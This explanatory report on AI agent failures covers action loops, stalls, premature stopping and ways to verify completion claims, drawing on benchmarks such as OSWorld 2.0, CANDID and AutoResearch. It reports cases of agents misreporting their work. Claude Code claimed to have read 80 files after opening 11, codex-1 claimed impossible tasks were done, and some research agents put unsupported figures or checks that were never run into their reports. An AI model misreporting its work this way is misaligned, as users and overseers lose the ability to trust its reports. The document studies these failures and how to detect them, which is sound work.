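In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a job in time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Later it stopped updating its scratchpad, which still listed a balance of $152,000 while the real balance fell to −$3,000. Grok 4.20 noted that it had enough money for one month and named a client to avoid. When it had enough money for only six days, it accepted a job from a different client, for whom it had never successfully completed a job.

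### What the scratchpad correlation can show

He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success in YC-Bench. The three richest models all wrote notes often, but the pattern is much less tidy below them:

| Model | Scratchpad writes per 100 turns | Average final funds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | $1.27 million |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | $1.21 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | over $1 million |
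| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | $394,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | $103,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | $14,000 |

The published averages for all 12 models give a rank correlation of about 0.66 between writing notes and final funds, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between commands per turn and final funds is about 0.57, and 12 models are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Without the top three models, the correlation for notes drops to about 0.33.

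Notes could plausibly help, because an agent that doesn't record which clients are hostile will forget them after 20 turns. The best models did write explicit rules against taking jobs from hostile clients. But a better model would probably write more notes and also choose better contracts, even if the notes contributed nothing. The instructions also told every agent to use the scratchpad, so the note count partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Showing that notes cause success would require taking the scratchpad away from some agents and comparing the results.

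The closest experiment varied how many turns of history four of the models could see. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote very few notes, ended with 123% and 27% more funds when they could see 30 turns instead of 20. GPT-5.4, which wrote the most notes, did best with 20. These results fit the idea that notes replace lost memory, but all four models did worse once the history grew beyond their best length, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

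YC-Bench advances the clock automatically after five idle turns, so an agent that makes no calls still has to pay its staff. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano averaged fewer than 0.1 commands per turn over thousands of turns, and He and colleagues conclude that in most of these turns the models reasoned but did not act. These figures may be unreliable, because the same column lists 0.24 commands per turn for Gemini 3 Flash, which He and colleagues describe as repeating four commands every turn.

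### Getting the agent to call its tools again

In Vending-Bench, o3-mini received a continuation prompt to use its tools, but it was already writing as if it were using them. The prompt did not indicate that the call had failed. A better prompt would explain that the last message contained no valid call and that the date had not changed, and give the correct format. Backlund and Petersson report no run with such a prompt, so it is unknown whether it would have helped o3-mini recover.

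The harness can check the format of each call and return a specific error if it is malformed. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a check that runs before each proposed call. If a required parameter is missing, for example, the error names it and the agent can try again. After a set number of failures, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person. This check can't catch responses that contain no call, like o3-mini's, so the harness needs a separate rule for those.

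Stricter formats don't remove the problem. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which models using a dedicated function-calling mode made about 77.5 incorrect calls on average, compared with 21 for models that received the format in the prompt. The result applies to tasks with several calls, and the models tested are now old.

The harness could also repair the call. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) tried three simple repairs on 100 outputs from diffusion models, which generate text differently from the models in most agents. After the repairs, 79% of the remaining failures were still too damaged to parse. Repair is also risky when a broken call is ambiguous, because the harness may carry out an action the model never requested.

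There is better data on reminders, although it mostly concerns repeated calls. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetics software, a reminder stopped the repetition in 12 of 14 cases. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found a lower rate across 1,080 runs. Repeated calls stopped after 80 of 164 warnings, and the agent made a substantive change in only 20 of those 80 cases. The repetition might sometimes have stopped without a warning, so these figures may overstate the benefit. Because agents often stopped repeating a call without making a substantive change, a reviewer should check what the agent did after a reminder, not only whether the unwanted behaviour ended.

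Restarting from a clean context sounds like a more reliable fix, since it removes the failed attempts that the model might copy. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this with six very small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. He measured whether recording a failed call makes the model less likely to repeat it:

```
gain = log P(failed call | context before the attempt)
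     - log P(failed call | context with the attempt and its error)
```

The gain, which would be positive if a model had learned from the error, was negative for all six models. Given four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the record contained that call. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, regardless of what the error message said about it.

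Gumaan then compared several remedies. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and eliminated exact repeats. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't reduce repetition. Deleting the attempt and retrying from a clean context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and didn't change task success. The restart restored the context that had produced the mistake, and a model that always picks its most probable response will then repeat the mistake.

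o3-mini is a much larger model, and it had used the correct format for hundreds of messages before it failed, so a restart might have worked better in its case. Gumaan's results suggest removing the imitation calls and adding a brief account of the failure, together with the current date and stock. The harness should also limit how often it tries. Joshi recommends a limit on every safeguard of this kind, and a rule that stopped the run after three responses without a call would have ended o3-mini's stall after about six messages instead of 1,300.

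## Spotting repeated actions and stalled progress in computer-use runs

In Vending-Bench, o3-mini stalled because it wrote about tool calls without making them. An agent can also stall even when every call works. This is common in computer use, where an agent operates ordinary software through the screen. For example, a click on an empty spot is a valid action but does nothing.

### How a computer-use agent works

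A computer-use agent runs in the same loop as other agents, but at each step the model receives a screenshot along with the task, usually with a few earlier screenshots and its responses to them. It answers with an action, such as clicking at given coordinates, pressing a key, scrolling or typing text. It ends the run by outputting a termination signal, often the word DONE.

In OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents, a program checks the state of the computer after each task to decide whether the agent passed. The tasks take a person a median of about two minutes, and the strongest agents now pass roughly 80% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a successor with 108 longer workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent claims expenses for a conference trip. It has to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts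 in an inbox, check them against bank records and fill in a form, and a new email may change the task while it works.

### Counting repeats by hand

In this fictional run, an agent tries to export a document and gets stuck on a button that it keeps missing.

```
step   action              screen afterwards
 1     click(88, 40)       File menu open
 2     click(102, 215)     export window open
 3     type("report")      file name filled in
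 4     click(640, 480)     unchanged
 5     click(640, 480)     unchanged
 6     click(640, 480)     unchanged
 7     click(640, 480)     unchanged
 8     click(640, 480)     unchanged
 9     press("tab")        Export button highlighted
10     press("enter")      question about replacing a file
11     click(580, 402)     export window closed
12     DONE
```

The run's 12 steps have 11 transitions between them. In four of these (4 to 5, 5 to 6, 6 to 7 and 7 to 8), the agent repeats its previous action, so the repeat rate is 4/11, or 36%. The agent wasted five clicks, but the first wasn't a repeat. Some researchers divide by the number of steps instead, which gives 4/12, or 33%.

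The rate depends heavily on the length of the run. The same five clicks in a 100-step run would give a rate of 4/99, or about 4%, which looks harmless. A reviewer should therefore also note the longest streak, which is five in both runs.

To intervene, a harness has to detect repetition before the run ends. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), a method for controlling small computer-use agents, compares each proposed action with the last five. It flags a click if at least two recent clicks of the same type landed within 80 pixels of it. In the example, the flag comes before step 6, early enough to prevent three of the five clicks. The 80-pixel margin also catches an agent that moves the pointer slightly each time. Typed text and key presses have to match exactly, because typing a different word is a different action.

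### Why scrolling sets off a false alarm

Suppose that steps 4 to 8 were five scrolls down a long document. The repeat rate is still 36%, and Lee and Choi's rule would flag the third scroll, although the agent is reading new text each time. The remedy is to count a repeat only if the previous action left the screen unchanged:

```
step t is a stalled repeat if
    action t is equivalent to action t-1, and
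    the screen before action t matches the screen before action t-1
```

| Steps 4 to 8 | Repeats | Stalled repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Five clicks with no effect | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Five scrolls that each reveal new text | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Five scrolls, with the document ending at the third | 4 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

In the last row, the fourth scroll is the first to have no effect, so only the fifth counts as a stalled repeat.

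A clock or a blinking cursor changes a few pixels when nothing has happened, so a comparison of screenshots has to ignore small differences. But this can also hide real changes, such as a ticked checkbox. Comparing only the area around the click would help, as would comparing the list of controls that the operating system provides for screen readers. On slow pages, the harness may take its screenshot before the screen changes and wrongly conclude that the action did nothing. Yuan and colleagues had their harness pause for three seconds after every action.

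The screen can also change while the agent makes no progress. In one OSWorld 2.0 workflow, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around a travel-booking page. The agent sees the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. Every screenshot is different, so the formula above would count no stalled repeats, however long this went on.

Sometimes a repeated action causes errors because it works every time. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, describes an agent that created a new sheet in Excel but did not signal that it was done. It kept activating the new-sheet control and created extra sheets. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the result with the request, which was for one sheet.

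An agent that alternates between two useless clicks has a repeat rate of zero, because no action matches the one just before it. Lee and Choi therefore also look for cycles of two to four actions. A reviewer working by hand will find it easier to look for screens that keep reappearing.

When their rule flags an action, Lee and Choi show the same model the current screenshot and the recent steps and ask whether the agent is stuck, rather than comparing screens automatically. This check can also go wrong. In one of their examples, an agent installing Miniconda, a software package, pressed Enter repeatedly to page through the licence. The model reported that the text was scrolling but the installation had made no progress, and classified this as a loop. The agent then typed "n" to skip the licence. This may well have been a false alarm, though Lee and Choi present it as a successful escape.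 Pressing Enter is a normal way to read a licence in a terminal, and answering no to one usually stops the installation.

### How often small models repeat themselves

Lee and Choi measured repetition in small open models that people can run on their own hardware. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B is a general model that handles both images and text, while OpenCUA-7B is specialised for computer use. They published several percentages that are easy to confuse because each has a different base. These are the ones for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B:

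| What happened | Share | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated its preceding action exactly | 29.8% | all steps |
| It repeated the exact action after a written warning about a loop | 61.5% | warnings |
| It failed the task after such a warning | 92.8% | warnings |
| It signalled DONE again after a checker had rejected DONE | 73.4% | rejections |
| It failed the task after such a rejection | 75.9% | rejections |

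The last four figures describe what happened after an intervention, so 61.5% is not how often the agent repeats itself overall. Lee and Choi don't report how many cases these figures are based on, or whether a run with several warnings counts once or several times. The 73.4% probably includes DONE signals that came some steps after the rejection, because in 44.3% of cases the agent's next action went back to a recent target, and the two shares add up to more than 100%.

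The first row is the best measure of how common repetition is. On average, the share of repeats in this model's steps is almost as high as the 33% in the export example, which had five identical clicks out of twelve steps. The figure was 32.1% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B but 7.1% for OpenCUA-7B. This measure doesn't take the screen into account, so some of these repeats will have been legitimate scrolling.

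*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that small models repeated actions at a markedly higher rate in failed runs than in successful ones. Failed runs were also longer, averaging 2.8 times as many steps as successful runs for EvoCUA-8B and 2.5 times as many for Qwen3-VL-8B.

This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, since hard tasks probably produce both and a stuck agent's run is longer by definition. Still, when there are hundreds of runs to review, unusually long ones with many repeats are good ones to read first. Reading only those would miss other failures. Wei and colleagues found that a sizeable share of failed runs ended with the model declaring the task done, and in these runs the agent had often drifted from the goal while each action still looked sensible.

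### More steps replace one failure with another

Lee and Choi tested whether allowing more steps helps agents that run out of them, using budgets of 15, 50 and 100 steps on OSWorld. They also varied how much of its past the agent could see, giving it zero, one or four earlier screenshots with its responses.

The main failures in nearly every setting were looping and declaring success on an unfinished task. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was more prone to looping and OpenCUA-7B to false success. Agents rarely ran out of steps without looping, except when the limit was 15 steps. With a larger step budget or a longer history, fewer runs hit the limit, but more ended in a false claim of success.

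As a result, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 steps hardly changed the success rate:

| Model | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 27.2% | 26.1% |

These are averages over five runs of 361 tasks, and the differences are within the normal variation between runs. The extra steps didn't help OpenCUA-7B because it usually stopped too early to use them. With a budget of 100 steps, it reached the limit on only about 19 tasks and falsely declared success on about 241.

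Making it harder for an agent to stop can reduce false successes but cause more runs to reach the step limit. Lee and Choi accepted DONE from OpenCUA-7B only if four further samples from the model all agreed. False successes fell by about 70 tasks, but successes rose by only about 16, and about 45 more tasks reached the step limit. Most of the runs that were kept from stopping apparently continued without finishing the task.

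An agent's new version may no longer time out yet be no better at completing tasks. The number of runs that hit the limit is informative only alongside the success rate and the number of false completions.

### Breaking a loop

The simplest way to interrupt a loop is to tell the agent about it. Lee and Choi adapted the Loop Breaker method from an earlier system. Before each action, the model examines its recent steps. If it finds a loop, the harness adds a note to the next prompt, listing what to avoid and suggesting a new direction. With a budget of 50 steps, this raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate only from 35.3% to 37.0%. The agent often ignored the note, as the 61.5% in the table above shows. A similar checker, which rejected doubtful DONE signals with an explanation, lowered the success rate to 34.2%.

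CANDID doesn't leave the decision to the agent. Once the rule and the model agree that the agent is stuck, the harness intervenes:

1. It asks the model for four alternative actions from the same screen.
2. It removes DONE, any action it can't execute, and any action that matches the loop.
3. If one action is left, it executes that one. If several are left, the model chooses among them.
4. If none is left, it executes the original action.

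In the clearest example, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty. One of the alternatives was to type the web address directly, so the model could produce a better action but had not picked it.

CANDID combines this loop recovery with the unanimous vote on DONE. Together they raised the success rate from the baseline by 3.5 percentage points to 38.8%, or about 13 more tasks out of 361. Across three models and two budgets, the gains ranged from 2.0 to 4.5 points. Lee and Choi had chosen the controls for each model in advance, so Qwen3-VL-8B used only loop recovery and OpenCUA-7B used only the vote. The method added about 10% to the running time.

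A breakdown of 9,371 steps by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B may help explain why loop recovery didn't gain more. Recovery started on 2,496 steps, more than a quarter. In 1,070 of these cases the original action went ahead anyway, and the published counts imply that no usable alternative was left. The four alternatives were all different in 48% of cases, but in 84% they were all of the same type, such as four clicks in different places.

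Loop recovery started at least once on 192 tasks, and the agent completed only 34 of them, a failure rate of 82% compared with about 61% across all tasks. A confirmed loop is a useful warning sign, but the agent usually fails the task even if it escapes the loop. It may be looping because it doesn't know how to proceed, and if so, trying a different click won't help for long.

Results also depend on the settings. When Lee and Choi lowered the threshold from three similar actions to two, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate dropped from 34.8% to 33.0%, almost back to the baseline of 32.8%. The stricter rule probably hurt performance by interrupting legitimate repeats, such as a second click after a slow response. Sampling alternatives at every step was much worse, cutting Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate to 23.5%.

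Wei and colleagues hand the task to a stronger model when a small one gets stuck. After each step, their Stuck Monitor, a compact text classifier, scores the small model's last few explanations and actions. If the score passes a threshold, the stronger model chooses the next action. The researchers trained the classifier on examples labelled by a stronger language model, keeping only labels that were largely consistent across repeated attempts. A second monitor looks for completed stages and has the stronger model check them, to catch agents that have strayed from the task without looping.

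Wei and colleagues report that using both monitors achieves success comparable to using the strong model throughout, at up to 74.6% lower cost. This suggests that a stall often reflects the small model's limits, since a more capable model can continue from the same screen. The Stuck Monitor costs little to run because it doesn't process screenshots, but it therefore has to rely on the agent's own account to tell scrolling from a stall. It might miss a stall if the agent describes each useless click differently.

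### Stalls in everyday commands

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a fixed starting point. Kodandaram and colleagues collected more natural requests by having eight blind people use an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The participants normally use screen readers, which read the contents of the screen aloud. They gave 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mostly office software. The agent used GPT-5 during the study, and the researchers later repeated the same commands with four other models.

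GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, the highest share of the five models. It partially completed another 431, carrying out at least one necessary step but not finishing. Of these, 76 (17.6%) had a termination failure. Across all five models, 410 of 2,148 partially completed commands (19.1%) had one.

The label covers agents that stopped too early, continued without meaningful change, or repeated an action when they should have noticed they were stuck. It mixes premature quitting with action loops, and the published figures don't separate them. The 76 cases are 17.6% of GPT-5's partial completions but 6% of all commands. Kodandaram and colleagues classify a loop without any progress as an outright failure, so the 76 cases exclude runs in which the agent looped from the start.

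Other cases in the study look like premature quitting, though the study labels them differently. When one participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent failed to find the setting and reported that no such option existed. When another asked it to save a file as a PDF, the agent chose the format but never clicked the final Save button. A sighted user might notice the overlooked option or the open dialog at a glance, but someone using a screen reader has to go through the interface step by step to find out that the agent was wrong.

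The participants also avoided some tasks, including banking, and gave up on others after repeated failures. The success rates therefore cover only the commands that people still thought were worth trying.

### Long workflows and stronger models

OSWorld 2.0 is a better guide to how the larger models of mid-2026 behave. Yuan and colleagues score each workflow by checking the final state against a list of conditions, about 27 on average. An agent earns partial credit for the conditions it meets, but the workflow counts as complete only if it meets all of them. The budget was 500 steps. These are some of the scores at launch in June 2026:

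| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 |

The first three models could perform several actions in one step, so their step counts aren't comparable with those of the last two. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models may do considerably better.

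Yuan and colleagues also labelled the behaviour of four models on all 108 workflows. A run could receive several labels:

| Model | Repeated retries without progress | Stopped early or without enough checking | Ran short of steps or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 95.4% | 75.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.7% | 79.6% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5% | 83.3% | 0.9% |

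The labels are broad, so these numbers may be less alarming than they look. The first includes redundant checks, resets and changes of strategy as well as identical clicks. The second includes agents that stopped while still unsure of the result. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels from summaries of the runs, including its own runs, and people then verified them.

Repetition seems less of a problem in a separate breakdown of the agents' steps, where it almost never took up more than 2% of any model's step budget. The two findings can both be true if most runs contain a short spell of fruitless retries and few consist mostly of them. A loop of five clicks barely changes the repeat rate of a 300-step run, which is another reason to look for streaks. Waiting took up much more, 13.9% of all actions, though some of it may have been for pages to load.

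GPT-5.5 had the fewest runs with repeated retries and the most that stopped early. It ran short of steps or time in only one of 108 workflows. Raising its budget from 150 steps to 300 or 500 hardly helped here either, and its completion rate levelled off near 13%. A detector for repeated actions would find relatively little in its runs, because it more often failed by stopping before it had finished the work or checked the result.

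## Checking a claim that the task is finished

When an agent stops early, as GPT-5.5 often did in OSWorld 2.0, many users read only its last message, which may be a DONE signal or a written summary. A reviewer has to check whether the message is true and, if it isn't, whether the agent had good reason to believe it.

### Three ways to stop with work left over

Suppose an agent has to enter 12 invoices, and the system holds only three when the run ends. These fictional records show how that might happen:

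| | Final message | Results the agent received | Invoices in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial stop | "I entered 3 of 12. The other files would not open." | 3 saved, 9 errors | 3 |
| Mistaken belief | "All 12 invoices are in the system." | 12 saved | 3 |
| False completion claim | "All 12 invoices are in the system." | 3 saved, no further attempts | 3 |

A reviewer can recognise an honest partial stop by comparing the agent's final message with the state of the system. Telling a mistaken belief from a false completion claim also requires reading the results the agent received, because the final message is wrong in both cases. If all 12 saves returned a success message and the system later discarded nine invoices, the agent had good reason to think it had finished, and the fault lies in the tool. If the record shows only three saves, the agent had no basis for its claim.

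Compaction can make this distinction harder to draw. If it replaces nine errors with a summary in which the agent processed the invoices, the agent's claim that it finished is still false according to the complete log, but the summary caused the false claim. The reviewer should therefore read both the complete log and the text the model received at its last step.

A false completion claim doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. An agent that stops partway and says so may still have quit prematurely if it could have opened the files another way. But this does less harm than a false claim, because the user knows which invoices are missing.

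### The formal test and its judge

*Diagnosing with Insights* turns premature termination into a formula. In plain notation, it is:

```
premature termination = NOT goalMet(last output, end conditions in the history)
```

The software searches the history for the first step that contains an instruction about how the task should end. It adds any required answer format, such as a line labelled "Exact Answer". A judge, which can be a language model, then decides whether the last output meets these requirements. If it doesn't, the software flags the run.

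The formula doesn't include what ended the run, so it would also flag an agent cut off by its step budget. It could also use an outdated end condition if the user changes the request halfway through. Its biggest weakness is that it is applied to the last output and not to the state of the task. A judge who reads only that output could accept "All 12 invoices are in the system" even if some were missing. The test is therefore good at catching visibly incomplete answers but can miss a false claim of completion.

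The hard part is checking `goalMet`. A database query can do this for the invoices, but if the task is to flag the problems in a set of files, someone has to decide what counts as a problem and whether the agent looked hard enough.

Language models are still unreliable at this sort of diagnosis. The researchers tested their system, AgentScope, on 303 runs in which they had inserted ten types of failure. It identified the right type in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a language model given only the record and the list of types. These figures combine all ten types, so AgentScope's accuracy on premature termination alone may be higher or lower.

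Cemri, Pan and colleagues included premature termination in their 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, where several agents work on a task together. Their public dataset labels the types of failure in each run but doesn't mark the step where the run went wrong. The labels come from the agents' messages and tool calls, not from the files the agents produced, so the taxonomy is useful for naming a failure but much less useful for checking whether a piece of work exists.

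### A run that stopped after four turns

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers. Without human help, each agent had to work through six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing its own report. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

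One run of Alibaba's qwen3.7-max lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis and a way to falsify it, then said it was stopping after the first stage and was ready for the next instruction. It ran no experiment, left its results file empty and scored zero.

The agent quit prematurely but did not falsely claim to have finished, and it accurately described what it had done. It seems to have treated an unattended task as a conversation in which someone would reply. In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results and asked what to focus on next. That message caused the harness to end the run and kill the job. A continuation prompt might have rescued both runs.

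Stopping early appears to account for a small part of the 12,712 failures that Fei and colleagues recorded across the 800 runs. They group it with tinkering with minor settings and persisting with a failed approach, and the three together make up about 3% of the failures, or roughly 390 cases. They also warn that fixed limits on time and tokens may have led some agents to stop.

### Claims about impossible tasks

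The best-documented early case of false completion claims is in OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), which describes early tests of codex-1, the model then behind its coding agent Codex. When the task was extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that didn't exist, the agent "would often falsely claim to have completed the task". Later press coverage changed "often" to "sometimes".

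OpenAI responded by training the model in environments with missing files or the wrong code. It penalised results that were inconsistent with the model's actions, and rewarded the model for reporting what was missing. On a synthetic test set, the model correctly reported that it couldn't complete the task in 85% of cases, up from 15%.

That is a large improvement, but the test used the same general kind of problem as the training, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. The remaining 15% could include wrong or unclear explanations as well as false claims.

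Impossible tasks are useful for testing because any claim of success must be false. A reviewer can use this idea by adding the name of a nonexistent file to a long list of files for the agent to check. If the agent's report includes findings about that file, the rest of the report needs a much closer look.

### Eighty files, eleven opened

Nolan (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read 80 files one by one, report any problems and repair them where possible. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report. The user then discovered that it had opened only 11.

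Nolan got the story second-hand from Russell, and the article doesn't identify the user or the model version or include a log. It is therefore weak evidence about how often Claude Code does this, but a good example for working through a check.

The first step is to list the required outputs, preferably before reading the agent's summary, so that the summary doesn't influence the list. Here the user asked for three things per file: a reading of it, a list of its issues, and a fix for each issue that the agent could fix. The reviewer can then compare the list of 80 files with the files that the agent opened:

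```
coverage = distinct required files opened / required files
         = 11 / 80
         = 13.75%, or about 14%
```

The reviewer has to count distinct files because an agent might open the same 11 files many times, and 95 file-reading calls would then look like full coverage. The count also has to include every way of reading a file. A single shell command can print fifty files, and a sub-agent may keep its own log, so a search for one tool's name could underestimate the coverage.

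If there is no log, the reviewer can compare random entries in the report with the files they describe. With 69 of 80 files unread, one random check has an 86% chance of finding an unread file, and two checks have a 98% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are much weaker when the agent skips only a few files. If it skipped four, even 20 checks would miss all of them 31% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewer can tell a made-up entry from a real one, which is difficult if the agent guessed well from the file's name.

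Coverage of 14% is enough to reject the claim, because coverage sets an upper limit on how much of the work the agent can have done properly. Full coverage wouldn't be enough to accept it, since an agent that opened all 80 files could still have read only the first lines of each, or found a bug and not fixed it.

### Inspecting the outputs

After listing the outputs, the reviewer should open them instead of relying on the exit status, which is the harness's record of how the run ended. The four-turn research run ended with the normal status for a completed turn, and only the empty results file showed that something was wrong.

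Checking that the outputs exist isn't enough either. In another run from Fei and colleagues' study, the model glm-5.2 was supposed to name the weakest point of its own research. The field for this contained "To be filled in Stage F after re-reading report.md." An automatic check for a non-empty field would have passed it.

The individual claims also need evidence. An agent running gpt-5-mini reported that pruning a neural network (removing some of its connections) reduced its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as for the unpruned network. The lower number appeared only in the report, and no calculation had produced it.

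One agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro described a robustness check based on 30 items from one historical text and 14 from another, but its code contained no such check. A language model that graded the result still gave it full marks. As in the formal test, a judge that reads only the final text can't tell whether the work was done.

Fei and colleagues compared two judges on 50 runs that human experts had labelled. A language model that read only the transcript, in one pass, found 63.5% of the failures. An agent that could also open the files and run the code found 80.7%, and fewer of its reports were false alarms. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files, because the agent also worked through a detailed checklist. But a judge can't see some contradictions, like the one between the two energy figures, without opening both files.

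It also helps to check whether the agent recorded doubts about its own work. In one run, an agent reported as its main result that a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and called the finding "uninterpretable", but it left the claim in the opening of the abstract.

Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw and delivered the work without fixing it. They treat such labels as less certain than those based on a plain mismatch between files, so the exact share may be off. Still, it takes only a few minutes to search a report for the agent's doubts and check whether its conclusion accounts for them.

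### Evidence-carrying termination

Checking by hand is slow, and it happens after the agent has stopped. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes running the check when the agent tries to finish. Under its scheme, evidence-carrying termination, the agent can mark a task complete only by submitting a certificate that links each part of its answer to the tool results that support it.

The method also needs two records that the agent does not write. A contract lists the answers the task requires, the calculations the agent may use, and the period and subject that the evidence must cover. A ledger stores a receipt for every tool call, showing what the call returned and whether it worked.

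Say the task is to report a shop's total sales for March. A fictional certificate might contain this claim:

```
answer:       total sales, Leeds shop, March
value:        4,200
evidence:     receipt 1 (1-15 March, 2,000), receipt 2 (16-31 March, 2,200)
calculation:  sum
```

An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks the certificate in this order:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger. The program compares digests, which are short codes calculated from the contents, so it notices if either has changed.
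2. The certificate contains every required answer, nothing forbidden, and no conflicting records.
3. Every receipt it cites exists, and the tool call behind it succeeded.
4. The receipts cover the right subject and dates, and there are as many as the contract requires.
5. The contract allows the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation gives the value in the certificate.

If any check fails, the program sends the agent a message to continue, with a reason. A second receipt dated April would fail check 4, and a total of 4,500 would fail check 6.

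Liu first tested the program on fixed records. He generated 48 tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods, and used 12 for development and 36 for the test. Each task had one sound version and eight with a fault that should prevent the agent from finishing. The faults were:

- a completion signal with no answers
- evidence about the wrong subject
- a tool error hidden inside a call that appeared to succeed
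- evidence from the wrong period or group
- a missing answer
- a value altered after the agent retrieved it
- a citation of a receipt that doesn't exist
- a repeated call when a way forward was available

With 36 tasks and eight faults, there were 288 faulty records. Each method had to decide whether the agent could stop:

| Method | Faulty records accepted (of 288) | Sound records rejected (of 36) |
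|---|---|---|
| Agent's own completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Stopping rules from an existing agent | 252 | 0 |
| Check of the final answer against the correct one | 144 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the whole record | 56 | 18 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

The existing agent's rules were no better than accepting the agent's claim that it had finished. The language model caught most of the faults, but it also rejected half of the sound records. Even a check with access to the correct answers missed half of the faulty records, probably because a correct answer can rest on bad evidence.

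Liu designed the faults around the same requirements that the program checks, and he acknowledges that this favours the program, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. His tests with one check removed at a time are more informative. Without the check for missing answers, the program accepted all 36 records with a missing answer. Without the repeated calculation, it accepted all 36 with an altered value. Removing the check of subject and dates let through only 12 of 36, and removing the check for hidden errors let through none, because other checks still caught those faults.

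### What happens when the agent has to continue

Liu's second experiment is a better test, because it used live agents and 24 new tasks. Each agent started either with all the evidence it needed or with some of it missing, and had up to four decisions and three more tool calls. After setting aside two tasks that tested a different problem, Liu had 66 runs of each kind per method:

| Method | Stopped early without support (of 66) | Completed with support (of 132) |
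|---|---|---|
| Existing agent's full stopping system | 40 | 92 |
| Language model that reads the whole record | 18 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 |

Evidence-carrying termination prevented every early stop, but it produced only five more supported completions than the existing system. Both systems let the agent finish in all 66 runs that began with complete evidence. The published counts therefore imply that agents using certificates completed 31 of the 66 runs with missing evidence, compared with 26 under the existing system. The other 35 runs with certificates ended without an accepted answer.

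Lee and Choi saw a similar pattern in computer use, where making it harder to signal DONE mostly produced runs that reached the step limit. But a run that the system reports as unfinished is better than a false claim of completion, since someone can pick up the work. Compared with the existing system, each run took 0.9 more turns, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. For most tasks, that small increase is worth it to avoid acting on an unsupported answer.

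The method also worked on three kinds of fault that weren't in the first experiment, allowing no early stops in 18 runs, compared with six under the existing system. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, the tasks are synthetic, and nobody had independently reproduced the results when Liu published them in August 2026.

The agent can finish without meeting a requirement if the contract leaves it out, and the certificate can be consistent but wrong if the ledger contains false entries. The program can repeat only calculations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences and rankings.

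In the 80-file case, a contract could require a receipt for each file, and the program would then stop the agent from finishing while 69 receipts were missing. The program couldn't check whether the agent's comments on the other 11 files were any good, so that part of `goalMet` still needs a person or a capable judge.

### Coding agents that declare victory early

Long software projects add another difficulty because they often don't fit in one context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic found that an agent given a broad request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website, would often see in a later session that progress had been made and declare the job done.

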